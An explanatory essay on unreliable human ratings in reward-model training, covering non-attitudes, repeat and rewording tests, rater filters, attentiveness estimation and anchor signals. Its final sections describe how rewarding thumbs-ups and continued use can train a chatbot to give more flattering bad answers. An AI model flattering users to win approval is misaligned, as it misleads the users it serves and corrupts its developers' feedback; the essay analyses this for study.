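In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared Americans' answers to the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people's answers changed so much that they seemed almost random. Converse concluded that much of the public had no real opinion on these questions but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

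In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) estimated how much vague wording makes answers vary and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to the wording instead. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* treats the dispute as still open. The answer matters to a developer, who can discard a non-attitude but should rewrite a vague question and keep the rater.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these ideas to human feedback. They sort ratings into four types and illustrate them with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers out of 100. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart.

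| Type of rating | What lies behind it | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A misread or confusing task | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
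| Genuine preference | A real opinion, though perhaps not a firm one | A reply that agreed with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, treat constructed preferences with caution, and fix the task when it confuses people. Their classification relies on judgement. They called a case a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so it isn't surprising that every greeting was put in that group. They also looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the table doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

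They propose three main tests. Repeating a question can reveal non-attitudes, rewording it can reveal constructed preferences, and swapping the order of two answers can reveal raters who favour an answer because of its position. They ran the first two tests but not the third.

For the rewording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 chatbot prompts were, from 0 to 100. They picked out seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three to be equivalent. In 17% of cases, a person's ratings of two equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

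The two reactor prompts received average ratings of 80 and 65. If raters had answered at random, they wouldn't have leaned in the same direction. Either the wording swayed many of them the same way, or they saw a real difference that the researchers had dismissed. As in Achen's reply to Converse, the questions may be part of the problem.

### What repeated questions can reveal

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test in which ten people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, then judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

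When people make the same choice twice 68% of the time, there are two very different possible explanations. One is that 36% of the choices reflect firm preferences and people make the rest by tossing a coin. Those coin-toss choices match half the time, so overall agreement is 36% plus half of 64%, or 68%. The other is that everyone leans towards the same one of two answers and picks it 80% of the time. They then pick it twice 64% of the time and pick the other answer twice 4% of the time, which also adds up to 68%.

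In the first case, a developer should discard most of the data. In the second, all of it is informative, and averaging over many raters would recover the preference. Repeating the question separates the two cases slowly. If people answered it four times, all four answers would match 44% of the time in the first case and 41% in the second. Asking only twice also can't distinguish people who changed their minds from people who answered at random (Zaller and Feldman, 1992).

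*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its reward model only on strong preferences because slight ones were less stable. This discards mild but genuine approval, as charging for a thumbs-up would.

Asking people to explain a choice is not a reliable substitute for asking again. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between two chatbot answers and then justify their choice. In 200 trials, the justification page secretly showed the rejected answer. Participants didn't report 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. They couldn't see the answers side by side at that point, so some may have had a real preference but forgotten which text it belonged to. Either way, a sensible explanation doesn't show that the recorded choice is the one the person made.

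A developer may also overlook unreliable ratings because they have little effect on accuracy, the usual check on a reward model. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. When Wu reversed 10% of the choices in a training set, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 30% of the choices did far more damage when they were the closest comparisons than when they were the clearest. If slight preferences are the least stable, errors will tend to occur in the close comparisons, where they do the most damage.

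Testing raters for consistency can be inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 job.

### Removing noise or removing people

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. The filter uses a third measure, separate from the repetition and rewording tests, that compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random groups of prompts.

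PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe prompts on similar themes, so varied ratings may reflect careful reading. Suppose one rater scores five prompts about self-harm at 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90, and another scores them at 10, 30, 60, 90 and 100. If random groups of each person's ratings have a variance of 1,000, the first rater's inconsistency ratio is about 0.01 and the second's is about 1.2. The second rater looks unreliable but may have noticed that some prompts asked how to prevent self-harm.

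The headline figures also overstate the effect of filtering. The 13.2 points are the gap in harm ratings between the more consistent half of the raters, who gave higher ratings, and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that. The 18.6% comes from simulated panels of five raters. Panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts. The published figure appears to add the two counts.

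Filtering changes the verdict on 11% of prompts, a substantial effect, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter wouldn't obviously exclude a particular group, though it would favour people with stricter views of harm. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

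Many filters compare each rater's answers with other raters' answers instead of with the rater's own, which puts raters with minority preferences at greater risk of being filtered out. Suppose 70 of 100 raters always prefer the shorter of two answers, 20 always prefer the longer one, and 10 click at random. Shorter answers then get 75% of the votes.

| Filter | Who remains | Votes for shorter answers |
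|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | 75% |
| Remove the 20 raters who agree least with the majority | 70 who prefer short answers, 10 random clickers | 94% |
| Remove raters who contradict themselves on any of five repeated questions | 70 who prefer short answers, 20 who prefer long ones, almost no random clickers | 78% |

The agreement filter removes every sincere dissenter but keeps every random clicker, because random clickers match the majority half the time. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found a similar problem in methods for filtering spam from subjective ratings. Spammers were often less random than honest raters, and the methods worked best when they removed very few people.

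*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a model designed to separate spam from systematic disagreement between groups. In simulations, it recovered the views of both a majority and a minority with a quarter as much data. But it performed poorly when too few minority raters had judged an item, and a developer has to know which groups to look for.

Repeating questions is fairer to dissenters, but it misses some unreliable raters. A lazy rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and so is a user who falls for the same flattery every time. Consistency is evidence that raters aren't answering at random, but not that they would still approve if they knew more.

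### Inferring attentiveness from choices

A developer can repeat questions to hired raters, but can't easily do so with ordinary users, who write their own prompts, and can't plant golden questions in their chats either. Cai and Li's *Users as Annotators* suggests a test that users wouldn't notice. The chatbot offers a user two answers to choose between, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Users who read the answers should choose the stronger model's answer more often than those who click at random.

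Let $\mu$ be the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive user prefers the stronger model, and let $\eta$ be the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who tosses a coin to 1 for someone who always reads. Then

$$P(\text{choose the stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.7. A fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, and one with an attentiveness of 0.1 picks it 52% of the time. If a user picks it in 15 of 20 comparisons, the evidence for full attentiveness over near-random clicking is

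$$\left(\frac{0.70}{0.52}\right)^{15}\left(\frac{0.30}{0.48}\right)^{5} \approx 8.2$$

The choices are about eight times as likely from the attentive user as from the nearly random one. If the developer initially thinks half its users are attentive and half are nearly random, it can calculate the chance that each user is attentive.

| Times the user chose the stronger model | Evidence for $\eta = 1$ over $\eta = 0.1$ | Chance that the user is attentive |
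|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 8.2 | 89% |
| 12 of 20 | 0.82 | 45% |
| 10 of 20 | 0.18 | 15% |
| 5 of 20 | 0.004 | 0.4% |

The developer then uses these results to improve its initial guess. If these four were its only users, their average chance of being attentive would be 37%, so it would replace the guess of 50% with 37% and recalculate. The first user's chance would fall from 89% to 83%. The developer repeats both steps until the numbers barely change, a procedure called expectation–maximisation. Cai and Li's version also re-estimates the attentiveness levels, which this example fixes at 1 and 0.1. Finally, the developer trains only on choices from users who are probably attentive.

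The method needs an outside estimate of $\mu$. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a $\mu$ of 0.6, or mostly clicking at random with a $\mu$ of 1 and an attentiveness of 0.2. Cai and Li suggest estimating $\mu$ by having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen comparisons.

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users. A reward model made a user's choices when the user was attentive, and a coin toss made them otherwise. In the four main tests, training on the most attentive 80% of users instead of all of them raised the trained model's win rate over the original by 1 to 6 percentage points. They also varied the gap between the two models that wrote the answers.

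| Models that wrote the answers | $\mu$ | Win rate, all users | Win rate, filtered users | Win rate if attentiveness were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models were equally good, the filter had no effect, because attentive users also split their choices evenly. A wide gap in quality makes attentive users easier to identify, but users then read many poor answers, and their choices may be less useful for training.

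The win rates also came from a reward model, so the tests measure how well the filter recovers that reward model's preferences and can't show whether it recovers what people value. All the attentive simulated users had the same preferences, so the tests included nobody who sincerely preferred the weaker model.

Users who prefer the weaker model are a serious problem for the method. The user who chose the stronger model only 5 times in 20 gets a 0.4% chance of being attentive. But someone tossing a coin would choose it that rarely only about 2% of the time, so this user probably really prefers the weaker model. They may like its shorter answers or work in a field it handles better. The formula can't represent that preference because attentiveness can't be negative, so it classifies them as careless.

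Cai and Li suggest grouping users by topic and giving each group its own $\mu$. That would help a chemist whose questions the weaker model answers better, but not a chemist who likes short answers when most chemists don't. A developer could instead set aside users who choose the weaker model unusually often and examine their choices separately.

A user who prefers flattery can also look attentive. If the stronger model gives the more flattering answer in 90% of comparisons, a user who ignores the content and always picks the more flattering answer will choose the stronger model 90% of the time. The filter would rank that user above a careful reader who chooses it less often.

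### Anchoring on one trusted signal

A developer can try to learn what each kind of behaviour reveals instead of judging users. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this for Twitter's notifications about recommended tweets, using data on millions of users. They chose a rare signal they trusted, a click on "See less often", as an "anchor" and used it to interpret common signals such as replies and likes.

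Suppose users value half of all tweets and never click "See less often" on a tweet they value. If they click it on 1% of all tweets, they must click it on 2% of the tweets they don't value. Suppose also that they click it on only 0.14% of the tweets they reply to. Since 0.14 is 7% of 2, they must not value about 7% of the tweets they reply to, so a reply implies a 93% chance that the user valued the tweet.

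The calculation treats a click on the anchor as proof that the user didn't value the tweet. The general method also relies on three assumptions:

- The chance of clicking the anchor depends on whether the user values the tweet, whatever else the user did.
- Clicking the anchor doesn't cause any of the other behaviours.
- Once a user has clicked the anchor, knowing what led up to the click, such as opening the tweet, reveals nothing more about its value.

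The developer also has to describe correctly how the behaviours affect each other. Users often opened a tweet to see what it was before clicking "See less often". In a model that left out this relationship, opening a tweet counted as evidence that the user didn't value it. The table gives the estimated chance that a user valued a tweet, given each behaviour, under three models. Without any information about behaviour, the chance is 50%.

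| Behaviour | All signals independent | Most links included, but not the one from opening to "See less often" | All links included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification in the app | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Replied | 36% | 57% | 93% |
| Liked | 58% | 67% | 95% |
| Retweeted | 68% | 72% | 96% |
| Lingered for more than 20 seconds | 2% | 30% | 99% |

The full model's ranking of clicks, replies and retweets seems sensible, but Milli and colleagues chose the model for that reason. They didn't check the estimates against users' own accounts of which tweets they valued, though they recommend doing so. The estimate for lingering is hard to believe, since people also linger on tweets that anger them. If they don't click "See less often" afterwards, the model counts their attention as evidence of value.

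Milli and colleagues rejected likes as an anchor because people also use them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. A chatbot developer who used expressions of regret as an anchor would miss users who have adopted a false belief, so a failed software test or an expert's correction would be better.

### Combining a cheap signal with a costly one

Suppose experts have judged 1,000 answers and found 500 good and 500 bad. Users give a thumbs-up to 300 of the good answers and 200 of the bad ones. A month later, they are still using 400 of the good answers and 100 of the bad ones. An answer with a thumbs-up therefore has a 60% chance of being good, and an answer still in use after a month has an 80% chance.

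A thumbs-up is 1.5 times as common for good answers as for bad ones, and continued use is four times as common. If the two signals are independent among good answers and among bad ones, the developer can multiply these ratios. An answer with both signals is then six times as likely to be good as bad, an 86% chance. The thumbs-up adds six percentage points to the 80% chance from continued use alone.

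Now suppose 100 of the 500 bad answers are flattering. Users give a thumbs-up to 80% of the flattering answers and keep using 60%. For the other 400 bad answers, the rates are 30% and 10%. The totals are the same as before, with 200 thumbs-ups and 100 answers still in use. But 60 bad answers now have both signals, compared with 40 if the signals were independent. Since 240 good answers also have both, the chance that an answer with both signals is good is 240 out of 300, or 80%. The thumbs-up adds nothing, because flattery makes users more likely both to give a bad answer a thumbs-up and to keep using it.

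If the developer rewards both signals in training, flattering answers may become more common. Suppose half of the new model's 1,000 answers are still good, but 300 of the 500 bad ones are now flattering.

| Signals from the user | Chance the answer is good, assuming independence | Actual chance before training | Actual chance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Continued use | 80% | 80% | 67% |
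| Both | 86% | 80% | 62% |

After training, a thumbs-up alone is no evidence of whether an answer is good. If the answer is still in use, a thumbs-up makes it slightly less likely to be good, because flattering answers attract more thumbs-ups than good ones do. A developer who kept using the first column would estimate an 86% chance that an answer with both signals is good, when the actual chance is 62%.

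The developer therefore has to re-estimate the weights after each round of training, using answers from the new model. Milli and colleagues recommend refitting their model regularly for a similar reason. After Twitter made videos play automatically, for example, watching one presumably revealed less about whether the user valued it. But refitting isn't enough if training has also changed what the anchor means, as it would if a more flattering chatbot led fewer users to complain about bad answers.

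An independent check can be small. If experts judged a random sample of 100 answers that had received both signals, they could estimate the share of good ones to within about ten percentage points. That would be enough to notice a fall from 80% to 62%.
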